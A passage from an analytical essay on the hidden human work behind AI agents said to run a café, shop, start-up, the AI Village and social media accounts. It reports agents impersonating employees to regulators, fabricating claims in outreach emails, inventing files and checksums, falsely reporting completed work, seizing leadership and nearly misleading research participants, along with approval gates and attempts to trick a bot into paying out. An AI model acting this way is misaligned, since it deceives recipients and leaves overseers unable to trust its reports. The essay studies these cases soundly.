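| Technical faults | Luna listed "broken tools" among its problems | An Andon Labs employee who lives near the café looks after the till and the technical side |
| Dismissal | Luna gave warnings and recommended it | Andon Labs prompted the recommendation, reviewed it and carried it out |

Most of the right-hand column is work that needs a legal person. A language model can't sign a lease or be held liable for a breach of food law, so somebody has to take on those responsibilities however good the agents become. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* mentions that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to the city's regulators. Mona wrote the emails unaided, which supports the claim that it handled the permits, but it used the names of people who could be held responsible,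 apparently without asking them.

Andon Labs has been fairly open about the human work involved. Its post, quoted in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, begins with the company signing the lease. The routine technical work is harder to trace. In *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the shop opened, the agent Luna mentions having to work around broken tools, which somebody presumably fixed. A reader on Hacker News complained that articles about the café mean nothing without a list of the steps that humans performed. That goes too far, but a list with the hours spent on each step would clear up much of the uncertainty.

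### Who pays when the money runs out

Neither business has made a profit, and their published balances don't seem to include all the money that keeps them open.

Monitors in the shop display its finances. In September an SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of the AI's computing. The rent, reportedly $7,500 a month, would account for about $37,500 of that $40,000 drop over the five months since opening. The remaining $2,500 would have to cover everything else, including stock and wages, but one full-time worker at $20 an hour would cost more than that in a month. Andon Labs is therefore almost certainly paying some large bill, probably the rent or the wages, with money that isn't part of the displayed balance.

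Somebody must have put more money into the Stockholm café that Mona runs, or paid its bills directly. When a reporter visited in June for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the screen on the wall showed 18,486 kronor left of the original 300,000. Mona had lost another 715 kronor that morning. At 715 kronor a day, the money would have run out in 26 days. But the café was still open in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in.

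Mona told the June visitor that the café had to make money "because otherwise we cannot survive". Claudius's shop at the *Wall Street Journal* didn't close when it ran out of money either. Business owners commonly cover losses, but when they do, staying open for seven months is no evidence that the agent could support itself.

Publicity has helped too. Few new cafés get international news coverage in their first month, and some of the early customers came because of the experiment. The café took 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS. Total sales were only a little over $5,700 by May, when the Associated Press report in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) came out, so the rush had probably begun to fade. Luna's post likewise says that novelty brings people into the shop once, which won't sustain a three-year lease.

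### Who directs whom

Once an AI agent has employees, they do much of what counted as upkeep in Project Vend as part of their ordinary paid work. It also becomes less clear who directs whom, since an employee who corrects the agent several times a day is doing part of the agent's job as manager.

Disagreements between the agents and people are the best evidence of who is in charge, because when both sides want the same thing, the outcome is the same whoever decides. In some cases, the agent's decision stood. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista at the café, wanted a proper sandwich fridge, but Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate. At the shop, SFGate's reporter wasn't allowed to buy a soda from the clerk at the counter and had to order it from Luna over a telephone, which took longer.

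In other cases, the workers got their way. Grzelczak pointed out that ready-made sandwiches were spoiling before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to stop having them made in advance. When Luna tells Felix, the shop's clerk, to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the instruction to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Felix told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

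Felix can ignore a bad instruction at little risk because Andon Labs guarantees the workers' pay. The guarantee rightly protects the workers, and it also means Luna has staff who can safely overrule its instructions. An agent without human backers might not have such staff. If Luna's workers had feared for their wages, one of them might have tried to prise up the electrical cover.

In Stockholm the staff also make up for gaps in the agent's memory. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. In Landymore's article, Hanna Petersson attributes this to Mona forgetting orders once they drop out of the context window. The baristas, who could see the boxes, started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers can look at Mona's strangest purchases, as Willison mentions. The shelf is the café's closest equivalent to a public log of the agent's errors,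 but it omits any mistakes the staff caught before the goods arrived.

One delivery came close to being a removal test. Mona scheduled it for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when no one would be at the café, and it failed because the driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. During opening hours a barista would have let the driver in, and nobody would have noticed that Mona hadn't planned for access.

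By June, Andon Labs had switched Mona from Gemini to GPT-5.5 to compare the two. Grzelczak found the new Mona less relaxed. It checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. Asking for a count is a sensible way to make up for a bad memory. It is also a request for help, which Gemini didn't make when it over-ordered. But on the day of the visit there were no cinnamon buns, because Mona hadn't ordered any.

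### The first dismissal

In August 2026 several outlets reported that Luna had fired a human worker. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Barmann (2026) adds in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the worker had gone to buy snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew its permission.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the policy had disappeared from its memory. Luna warned a worker about lateness and arranged extra training, but the worker kept arriving late. Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its rules, then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

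Stan concludes that Luna didn't make this decision on its own, and Barmann suspects that people led it to the decision. Both seem right. Andon Labs' prompt made a repair by restoring a lost policy document, but it also steered Luna by raising the question of whether to keep the worker. If Luna needed only the document, its memory had failed, and a better scaffold could fix that. If it needed the question as well, it had also failed to notice that months of warnings weren't working. Andon Labs could have tested whether Luna needed the question by restoring the policy and waiting a week before asking anything.

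Andon Labs had good reason to require a human review of the dismissal whether or not Luna needed one, because few people would want a language model to dismiss someone unchecked. Luna did seem to need some checking, since it then quickly recommended a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview.

Lukas Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. If he is right, the intervention made up for a weakness in the agent, and a headline crediting Luna with the firing leaves out the most informative part of the story.

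### HurumoAI and its one human

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by AI agents, and documented it on the podcast *Shell Game*. According to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Ratliff was chief executive alongside an agent called Kyle, and other agents were in charge of marketing, technology and human resources. The agents ran on Lindy.AI, a commercial platform. Their main task was to create an app, and the result was Sloth Surf, which Ratliff called a "procrastination engine".

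The agents sat idle until a message or another trigger started them, and once they were talking to one another they could continue until they had used up the company's credits. Futurism's *AI From Accounting* describes them rushing to organise an offsite gathering without permission while Ratliff was away. They also reported work they hadn't done.

Each fault calls for a different kind of upkeep. A person, or a timer that a person has set, must wake an idle agent. A message limit can stop a runaway conversation, but if the limit takes effect too late, a person has to buy more credits. A false progress report is worse because nothing appears to be wrong. Ratliff had to check whether the work existed. In a company where the other executives are also language models, a false report can easily end up in everyone's notes.

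Ratliff writes in WIRED's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*, "The only human involved was me." But the Online Journalism Awards entry for his podcast, *Shell Game*, credits Matty Bohacek, a Stanford student, as technical adviser and says Ratliff launched the company with Bohacek's help. According to a summary of the season's first episode, *Minimum Viable Company* (2025), the agents kept no lasting memory between conversations without manual work, so Ratliff and Bohacek built systems to give them memory and autonomy. Rock-Torcivia also mentions a human intern, whom Ratliff hired to see how a person would respond to an AI supervisor.

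Ratliff probably meant that HurumoAI had no other human on its regular staff, and the podcast credits Bohacek openly, so this is hardly deception. Still, someone who read only that sentence would not learn about Bohacek, the adviser who helped supply the software that let the agents remember and act without being asked. Ratliff, the founder, supplied the idea, the job titles and the money, and did the checking.

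### Whether the help is a start-up cost

Operators can reply that every new business needs help. A human café owner also borrows money, takes advice, orders the wrong things and loses money in the first year. Andon Labs makes a version of this argument. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's September post, reports that Andon Labs accepts that the shop and café are losing money and blames high rents and the cost of human staff. The company finds that the businesses run noticeably better with each new model and expects them to make a profit eventually. The office vending machine went from losses to profits.

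The comparison is fair for some of the work. Andon Labs signed each lease once, and nobody will have to find Luna's painters again. But the prompt about the late worker, which came four months after opening, and the money that has kept the café going since June both look like ongoing upkeep, so the comparison doesn't fit them.

The reply also combines two claims, that an agent needs less help as its business settles down and that next year's model will need less help than this year's. Andon Labs' evidence is mostly about better models. Later models may well need less help, but that wouldn't make the help the present one needs a start-up cost. The vending machine's success may not carry over to new settings either. Lichtenberg reports that in a 2026 trial with about 25 *Fortune* journalists, Andon Labs' agent Vendo recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night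 before the event. Lukas Petersson's explanation was that agents do well with a single task but get overwhelmed by many at once. Running a shop or café involves many simultaneous tasks.

To show that the businesses needed help only while starting up, Andon Labs could publish the hours its staff spend on each one every month and any money they add. If the model and scaffold stay the same, the hours should fall while sales hold up. A second shop should also need much less help than the first. The strongest evidence would be a few months in which the business covered its rent, wages and computing while Andon Labs' staff did only what the law requires of an owner.

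In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform its own businesses run on, so that other people can hand companies over to its agents. This may soon give it more cases to draw on. According to technews's summary, Andon Labs acknowledges that large numbers of neglected autonomous businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first.

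## The AI Village: human steering, repair and approval

According to Binksmith, the AI Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Most of the evidence about it is online, because AI Digest publishes the agents' chat, including messages from its own staff, along with summaries of the goals. Reporters had to visit Luna's shop and Mona's café to find out who was doing what there.

### What AI Digest supplies

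The agents have their own computers and accounts, share a hosting token for putting websites online, and can email a helpdesk when they are in trouble. Staff repeat the week's goal in the system prompt so that the agents don't forget it. In mid-2026, AI Digest was spending about $10,000 a month on computing and infrastructure, not counting anyone's pay. The agents don't have to earn this money.

At first the agents worked for two hours each weekday. AI Digest raised this to three hours in July 2025, four in October and eight by July 2026.

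Binksmith writes that AI Digest staff "strongly avoid intervening" because they want to see what the agents do by themselves. They make exceptions for repairs, for understandable confusion about the tools, and sometimes when agents stray far from their goal. The July 2026 copy of Binksmith's account in the AI Village newsletter gives the longer eight-hour day but keeps the old estimate of one to four steering messages a week, so it doesn't show whether staff now write more often.

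### From a story to Dolores Park

In the Village's first months, anyone watching could write in the agents' chat. The best-known result from that period was a gathering in San Francisco's Dolores Park on 18 June 2025, which AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* calls the first AI-organised event.

People influenced the project from the start. AI Digest let the four agents choose their own goal, and they wanted to write an interactive story. Staff suggested that this was a little unambitious, so the agents added an idea from Twitter, an event for 100 people. GPT-4.1 wrote the story, *Resonance*, within hours, but getting an audience into one place to hear it took about a month.

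The list below combines the recap with the day-by-day summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. Claude wrote that summary, so some details may be wrong, but it quotes several messages word for word. Day 1 was 2 April 2025, and "Adam" is a staff member, presumably Binksmith.

- **Day 48:** The model o4-mini, which had just joined, described a 4,500-word draft that it had never opened. Adam told it to stop making things up.
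- **Day 51:** Gemini 2.5 Pro sent more than 40 messages in a row announcing that it would stop using its computer. Adam had to step in.
- **Day 55:** The agents were still looking for a venue, with a budget that OpenAI's o3 had invented. One place quoted at least $7,500. When they thought they would have to phone a library, a viewer offered to call for them, then pointed out that they could book online.
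- **Day 70:** Adam told the agents to forget about venues, pick a public park, skip the permit and concentrate on getting people to come. They settled on Dolores Park.
- **Day 71:** o3 kept typing the link to the sign-up form from memory and getting it wrong. After dozens of attempts, viewers taught the agents to paste it with Ctrl-V.
- **Day 73:** Adam told the agents that the sign-ups they thought they had lost had never existed.
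- **Day 76:** Claude Opus 4 checked the form and found eight real sign-ups. Larissa Schiavo volunteered to host, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had asked for someone on Twitter.
- **Day 78:** Twenty-three people came, by the recap's count. Schiavo read out the slides and the audience voted on how the story should go. When a slide turned out to be missing its text, Opus 4 rewrote it while they waited.

The false belief behind the Day 73 message began when o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and told 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file with that name, and the empty file made the list seem real. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contents. o3 also reported checksums, the codes that identify a file's exact contents, for files that didn't exist. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, AI Digest's review of the year, puts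 the time lost at more than eight hours, which matches four days of two hours each.

It is less clear who dispelled the belief. Several viewers told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Adam explained in his message that one agent had hallucinated the responses and that all of them had then saved the claim to memory. This may have worked better because it accounted for what the agents could see in their own notes. But he mentioned lost sign-ups and didn't name the list. The Claude-written summary also dates the search to Day 63, while the recap places it after the venue hunt ended. The recap's order fits Adam's message better.

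The correction may not have lasted, whoever ended the search. Kozobarich quotes a history of the Village, written by one of its later agents, that describes a similar-sounding dispute over a non-existent document. In that history, the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

Of all this help, the order to stop looking for a venue was probably the most important to the event. The agents had sent eight emails to venues in 26 days and secured nothing. The Ctrl-V lesson also mattered, since people can't sign up through a broken link. AI Digest also supplied someone to livestream the event. The agents did much of an organiser's work, including making the slides, website and form, promoting the event and finding a host, but a human did the organiser's job of deciding that the venue plan had failed.

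Viewers both helped and distracted the agents. They coached agents through CAPTCHAs and reminded them that they had no money, but also sent cat pictures and a "Liberation protocol" that wasted hours. Without an audience, the same agents might have been less distracted and more stuck, but nobody ran the month without viewers for comparison.

Schiavo answered a public request, which is to the agents' credit, but the choice of host is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who sees a tweet from an AI agent and offers to spend an evening following its instructions is probably already interested in AI. A yes from an ordinary events company would have shown more. Within weeks Schiavo was helping to run the Village. Gemini names her as one of its "human administrators" in AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*.

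### When viewers lost access to the chat

AI Digest's two accounts give different dates for the end of open chat. Tekofsky writes that it ended midway through a merchandise-selling contest that ran from 26 June to mid-July 2025. Binksmith writes that viewers could post from April to August.

AI Digest appears to have closed the chat twice. An editor's note in Gemini's post describes a switch to agent-only chat after viewers flooded the contest with invented news about squirrel and bear merchandise. If AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* is right, a viewer was still helping Opus 4 on 30 June, so the switch came no earlier than that day. On 16 July, Adam told the agents that the chat was open again for a holiday between goals. AI Digest's *Holiday* summary for that week describes viewers coaching the agents through T-shirt sizes and prices.

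Tekofsky seems to date the first closure and Binksmith the last. Neither gives the day of the final closure, and Tekofsky describes July to September as having no humans in the chat. Anyone using results from that summer as evidence of what agents do without viewers should check the chat for those days.

### Replacing some agents and removing others

The Village has run much longer than most of its agents. By 24 April 2025, about three weeks after the start, AI Digest had replaced three of the original four models. During the work on *Resonance*, one agent's place went from GPT-4.1 to o4-mini to Opus 4 within days. Nineteen models had taken part by the end of the year.

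Most of these changes happened because a newer model had come out, so they are weak evidence about whether the old one could have carried on. AI Digest removed two models for other reasons. Grok 4 couldn't work out how to call the Village's tools, and AI Digest retired it in October 2025 after about ten weeks. Shortly before that, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had built and deployed Grok's personal website for it. AI Digest removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months.

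The agents had once tried to deal with o3 themselves. Tekofsky writes in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that o3 had made itself leader of the event project, and viewers urged the agents to hold a vote. o3 announced that it had won without checking the result, but Sonnet checked and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3. o3 stepped down but soon put itself in charge of other things. With some prompting, the agents could remove o3 as leader, but only staff could remove it from the Village.

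Removing o3 counts as one intervention, but it may have replaced dozens of corrections, because the other agents tended to copy o3's claims into their notes. The removal may also partly explain Tekofsky's finding that agents worked much better by late 2025. It can't explain all of the improvement, because newer models also did better individually. In a chess tournament, Opus 4.5 played 15 matches, while 3.7 Sonnet played eight.

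### Three hundred emails and the approval gate

In October and November 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to reduce global poverty and then to create a popular daily puzzle game. Four Claude agents decided to promote their work by email. In two weeks they tried to send about 300 messages to charities and games journalists, and Tekofsky found that most contained false claims.

The false claims about poverty began with a rejection from Heifer International, which replied separately to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 had built the tool Heifer rejected, a web page for checking whether people qualify for benefits. Sonnet nonetheless told the others that Heifer had "validated" it. Later emails claimed that Heifer had tested the tool, then that it had adopted it, and then that it was deploying it worldwide. Opus's notes contained both the rejection it had received and Sonnet's version, and it used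 Sonnet's.

Most of the agents' first puzzle emails were accurate, but after five or ten messages they began to make things up, including teachers who used the game in class and testimonials from those teachers. A misunderstanding doesn't explain this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had caused staff so much other work, sent seven emails, all truthful.

The damage was small mainly because the agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody. No human checked messages before they went out, and AI Digest discovered the fabrications afterwards.

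In December AI Digest asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, and they chose to send thank-you emails. One went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Gizmodo quoted his furious public reply at length, and Willison traced the email to the Village. Tekofsky acknowledges that some recipients took the emails for spam, and reports that AI Digest responded to these incidents by telling its agents not to write to people unprompted.

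By June 2026, agents needed formal approval from staff to contact a stranger or post on a website meant for humans. They submitted the recipient and the text through a special tool, and staff approved the request only if they thought the message would be of substantial value to the person receiving it. Agents could reply to people who wrote first and could contact other AIs freely.

As Binksmith describes it, the gate consists of instructions from the scaffold to get permission first and, if refused, not to go ahead. The agent still has a working Gmail account and could still send email, so its compliance is some evidence of good behaviour.

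Tekofsky concludes instead from the emails that the agents were acting by themselves, because nobody in the chat told them to lie to charities. This seems right, and the emails are probably the best evidence in the Village's record that the agents chose their own strategies. Because of the emails, people now choose part of the agents' strategy.

### Testing the claim of near-autonomy

After viewers left the chat, the agents sold merchandise, ran an experiment with 39 participants and published a newsletter with 98 subscribers. Tekofsky describes these achievements as "almost fully autonomous", but notes that viewers often served as audience and customers. Tekofsky says that between July and September 2025, staff stepped in only to set goals or when agents seemed to give up or hit technical problems they couldn't get past.

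AI Digest also makes this claim in its public timeline, often stating under its opening message for a goal that the agents have since worked "almost entirely autonomously". The sentence appears above the July 2025 summary in which viewers explained how to price a T-shirt, and above a December summary and a June 2026 summary that both describe significant human help. It seems to be a standard caption, so a reader can't treat it as a judgement about any particular week.

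The summaries are more useful because they describe specific human interventions. In July 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to design a benchmark and test themselves on it. *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* says they wrote documents about it for ten days, until Adam told them on Day 118 that he would love to see them "actually 'doing stuff'". Opus 4 then began building a prototype about every 25 minutes, though it later claimed to have completed many more tests than it had. AI Digest's *Holiday* summary says that in August the agents failed for two days to share a working link to an online form, until a staff member, Zak, found the right link and pasted it into the chat.

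Both interventions arguably fit Tekofsky's description. Another, in September, directly affected one of the listed achievements. Staff intervened while the agents were recruiting people for their experiment, because the agents were about to mislead participants about payment and ethics board approval. Without the intervention, the agents would probably still have found participants, perhaps more of them, but by deceiving them. The merchandise shops also had help before the first closure. Viewers solved CAPTCHAs and worked out that Opus 4's shop wouldn't open because its name was too long, and AI Digest had supplied a staff member's details for identity checks. Of the three achievements, the newsletter seems to have had the least human help.

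For a week in December, AI Digest told each agent to choose its own goal, and the two Gemini agents chose to catalogue faults in their computers. AI Digest's *Each agent* describes an "Atlas of Friction" with entries such as "The Toast Blockade". On the second day, Adam wrote that the agents' own wrong inputs caused nearly all such apparent faults, and that the Geminis were especially prone to this mistake. His message led one of them to conclude that its whole project rested on misinterpretations, and it dropped the project.

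A log for that week might contain only the opening message and this correction, the least steering Binksmith's estimate allows. The correction changed the Geminis' work for the remaining days but seems to have changed nothing for Opus 4.5, which was writing to people about AI consciousness. "Almost entirely autonomous" was therefore true of some agents that week and doubtful for others, and an average over the whole Village would hide that difference.

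The correction also wasn't new. Adam had told Gemini 2.5 Pro much the same thing in July. In September the agents abandoned a debate contest to document bugs, despite his repeated reminders, and then found that they couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs. Recognizing this didn't stop the habit. Someone had to repeat the correction three months later, partly for a model that hadn't existed when Adam first made it.

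In June 2026 AI Digest asked its strongest agents to organise another event in San Francisco, and this time it assigned Schiavo to help. She offered two venues, signed the rental agreement for the one the agents chose, did the shopping and hosted the evening. The agents made the sign-up page, the printed material and the games, and one agent caught a wrong address before it went on the flyers. The agents were ready in five days. According to AI Digest's summary, 15 people came, though more than 70 had signed up.

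The newer agents were clearly faster and better at preparing, but AI Digest had removed the need to find a venue, which had defeated their predecessors, so the event did not show whether the newer agents could have found one. On the night, the scaffold still had to nudge two agents that kept pausing, and Schiavo called on another, Kimi K2.6, several times before suggesting that the rest improvise. Claude Fable 5 missed the event because Anthropic had suspended access to the model after a US government export-control directive, a problem the agent could not have solved itself.

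Outsiders can now check such accounts against the transcripts. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* includes about 123,000 chat messages from agents and humans, and a dated list of changes to the scaffold, whose code isn't public. The dataset leaves out internal operational tables and the exact prompts, so some repairs probably can't be traced. Its guide warns that agents misreport what happened and advises checking the screenshots.

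*An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026) is an outside check published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website. It examines a score that DeepSeek-V3.2 reported for its own outreach and finds that the agent's logs contradict the rise. If the article is right, somebody still has to verify what the agents report, even in late 2026. But a single machine-written article is thin evidence, and it tests whether an agent reported its results honestly, not how often people helped.

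Tekofsky's phrase is reasonably accurate about who chose the agents' actions from hour to hour, but too generous about how the Village stayed productive. Staff decided when a mistake had gone on long enough and which agents were too disruptive to keep. They made these decisions rarely, and readers can dispute the phrase because most of them were made in public.

### The human work in the Village

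"Needed" has the same meaning here as in the table for Project Vend.

| Human work | Kind | Where the public could learn of it | Needed or imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying computers, accounts, hosting and about $10,000 a month | Provisioning | Binksmith | Needed |
| Setting a new goal most weeks | Steering | The timeline and the chat | Imposed; the agents sometimes choose their own |
| Pausing the Village to fix the scaffold | Technical repair | Binksmith; the dataset lists lasting changes | Needed, but nobody has published how often |
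| Ending the venue hunt | Steering | AI Digest's recap | Probably needed for the event |
| Denying that the 93 contacts existed | Steering, and help from viewers | AI Digest's recap | Needed to stop the waste, though viewers' attempts failed |
| Solving CAPTCHAs and teaching agents to paste a link | Help from viewers | Timeline summaries | Needed by the agents of early 2025 |
| Hosting and livestreaming in Dolores Park | Physical | AI Digest's recap | Needed |
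| Telling agents that their "bugs" were misclicks | Steering | Timeline summaries | Needed by the Gemini agents, repeatedly |
| Replacing models with newer ones | Replacing the model | The timeline | Mostly optional |
| Removing Grok 4 and o3 | Retiring the agent | Tekofsky | Not needed to keep running; removing o3 probably helped the others |
| Stopping agents from misleading research participants | Steering | Tekofsky | Needed to keep the experiment honest |
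| Approving messages to strangers | Approval gate | Binksmith | Imposed, after the emails had shown why |
| Nudging idle agents | Automated upkeep | Kozobarich | Needed by some agents |
| Finding and hiring the 2026 venue | Physical and legal work | AI Digest's summary | Signature needed; nobody tested whether the agents could find a venue |

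## Social media agents: who posts, who approves, who pays

AI Digest's staff write to their agents in a chat that anyone can read. With most social media agents, readers see only the posts, and a post looks the same whether a program sent it on a timer, a person approved it or a person typed it. Readers mostly have to rely on what the owners disclose, though leaked data and posting times can serve as partial checks.

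### Truth Terminal and its operator

Truth Terminal has posted on X since mid-June 2024. Andy Ayrey made it by fine-tuning Llama 70B, an open model, on his conversations with a version of Claude Opus that he had prompted to drop its usual restraint. That October, the investors Horowitz and Andreessen described the bot in *Truth Terminal* (2024) as "an autonomous chatbot" that generates its content "independently". Andreessen had already given it $50,000 in Bitcoin.

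Ayrey himself claimed less. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* quotes him as saying that the bot's "tweets are its own", but that he filtered them before posting "to check for isms and infohazards" (prejudice and dangerous ideas). IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* reports that he approved the posts and decided whom the bot interacted with. The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly writes in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024) that Ayrey removed racist content, let sexual content through and picked which posts the bot would answer.

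Ayrey's description of the process in CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* suggests he did more than filter. The model's output branches, and he said that he selects branches, finds "the salient parts" and works his way down towards novelty. If a model offers five replies and a person posts the funniest one, the account will be funnier than the model's typical output, even though the model wrote every word. None of these sources gives the number of drafts Ayrey rejected, so outsiders can't tell how much of the account's character came from his choices.

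At least early on, he also decided when the program ran, so the agent was not keeping itself going. In the same interview, he recalls the bot telling him that it felt sad when he turned it off after playing with it.

The money also passed through Ayrey. In October 2024 an unknown person created a cryptocurrency, GOAT, inspired by a joke religion in the bot's posts. An X user asked the bot for a wallet address, and it replied with one. The wallet soon held about 1.93 million tokens, worth about $1 million on paper when the price reached 52 cents. Lazar points out that the bot could only act through Ayrey, whom he calls its "proxy agent". Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money, which Lazar thought was pointless because they would have had to trick Ayrey.

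Ayrey reported holding 1.25 million tokens of his own, then worth over $800,000. He also approved the posts, and he stood to gain if they pushed up the price. Lazar thought delight at the absurdity of it all drove Ayrey, and that may well be right. Still, his financial stake is a reason to want a record of which posts he chose.

The bot's website needed a more ordinary kind of help. Ayrey said that the bot had created a site for GOAT and co-registered its domain name, but Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* disputes this. It reports that the registration relied on Ayrey's two-factor authentication, and that a person had to contact the registrar's customer support to fix a fault in the domain's settings. Before the fault was fixed, a hacker apparently took over the site and used it to steal from visitors. Protos openly scorns the project, but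 the details are plausible, since Claudius's makers also expected authentication codes to stop an agent in 2025.

Ayrey told the BBC in October 2025 that full autonomy would be "irresponsible", so the filter was an approval gate he imposed. The attempts to trick the bot out of its money show why he might want one. Without the filter, Truth Terminal could probably have kept posting until X suspended it, but without Ayrey's other work it would have had no website and, according to Lazar, no way to spend its money.

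### Locking people out of the account

Even if Ayrey had posted everything the model wrote, nobody could have verified it, because he had the account's password and could post as the bot or delete its posts without leaving a trace. In 2024 a team from Nous Research and the cryptocurrency groups Teleport and Flashbots tried to remove this doubt with an agent called TEE_HEE. They criticised Truth Terminal in particular because a human had to copy its output and post it by hand.

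The team ran the agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or change while a program is running. People supplied an email account and an X account. The program then changed both passwords to ones it generated, removed phone numbers and connected apps from the X account, and ended every other login. It kept the key to a cryptocurrency wallet in the same way. After that, it posted every 30 minutes.

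The proof is a certificate, signed by the hardware, that contains the name of the X account and a fingerprint of the running software. Anyone can compare the fingerprint with the published code. If they match and the code does what it appears to do, no human has the password.

| Part of the agent | What the certificate covers | What still depended on people |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and wallet key | Nobody outside the sealed program has them | The team supplied the accounts and designed a release of the account passwords after seven days |
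| Loop and stored memory | Nobody has altered them since launch | The team wrote the code |
| Language model | Nothing | An outside service, OpenRouter, handled the model queries, and the team had to trust it |
| Machine | Nobody can tamper with the running program | The team could unplug it |
| Bills | Nothing | Somebody had to pay for the machine and the model |

The most serious gap in the proof is that the model ran outside the sealed area. For every post, a query went to an outside service, which sent back the text. The hardware proved who could post, but it didn't prove who wrote the posts, because the certificate would still have been valid if someone at the service had changed the text. Such tampering is unlikely and would take more effort than logging in to an account.

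The guarantee also lasted only until seven days after launch, when the program printed the account's credentials to a log so that the team could recover the account or pass it to another AI. After that, observers had to trust people again. The announcement was hard to check as published, because it has "TODO" in place of the locations of the certificate and the software images.

Without such a certificate, outsiders can't tell whether a person is choosing the posts, but the agent may still be choosing them, so the team is wrong to call any agent without one "just a sophisticated puppet". An agent with a certificate may also depend heavily on people in other ways. TEE_HEE's makers could end its run by unplugging the machine, and if the sealed program had hung, they could have done little except stop the machine, because they had shut themselves out. The experiment is good evidence that no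 human posted for the agent, but almost no evidence that it could have stayed in operation.

A program could post to X on a timer in 2024 without anyone copying and pasting, so Ayrey's manual work for Truth Terminal was a choice rather than a technical necessity.

### How an owner puts an agent on Moltbook

The same doubts apply to tens of thousands of accounts on Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, free software that Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025. An owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model and edits a few text files. Lewis (2026) describes the main ones in *Autoreflection*: SOUL.md sets out the agent's character, MEMORY.md holds a compressed history, and HEARTBEAT.md wakes the agent on a schedule.

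*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The owner installs a file of instructions from the site. The agent registers, and a human confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The agent also adds a line to its heartbeat file. It then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

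After set-up, an agent can post for as long as the computer stays on, the model's bills are paid and the account remains valid. Keeping it running can still take manual work. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a week in which researchers ran their own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes and manually restarted sessions that had hit limits on computing or requests. Those restarts would not have been visible on the site. Each agent completed about 400 of a possible 504 sessions.

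*When Agents Talk* (2026) calls Moltbook's agents "not fully autonomous" because their owners steer them through files that set their beliefs, tone and topics. It compares the agents to programmable personas, but says some owners probably leave a lot open. A file with one line about being curious constrains an agent much less than one that lists products to promote, and the site's readers don't see either file.

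The site's operator also steers the agents, at a much larger scale. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes in 40 days in archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files. Posts per day halved after the operator redesigned the checklist on about March 1. Agents did not follow gentle advice, such as upvoting good posts, until the operator made it a step in the checklist. One edit to the checklist file can change within an hour what thousands of agents do, and owners' logs of interventions would not include it.

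### Seventeen thousand owners

Much of the early excitement about Moltbook came from its size. On January 31, 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that they could read and change the site's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. It concludes that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

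The average is misleading, because anyone could register agents in a loop. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz had his own agent register a million agents. If those were part of the 1.5 million, everyone else had about 29 agents each. Most registered agents also did nothing visible. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 2.6 million agents by February 12, but another researcher's collection of posts and comments, which ran to February 10, contains only 55,932 authors, about 2% of that total.

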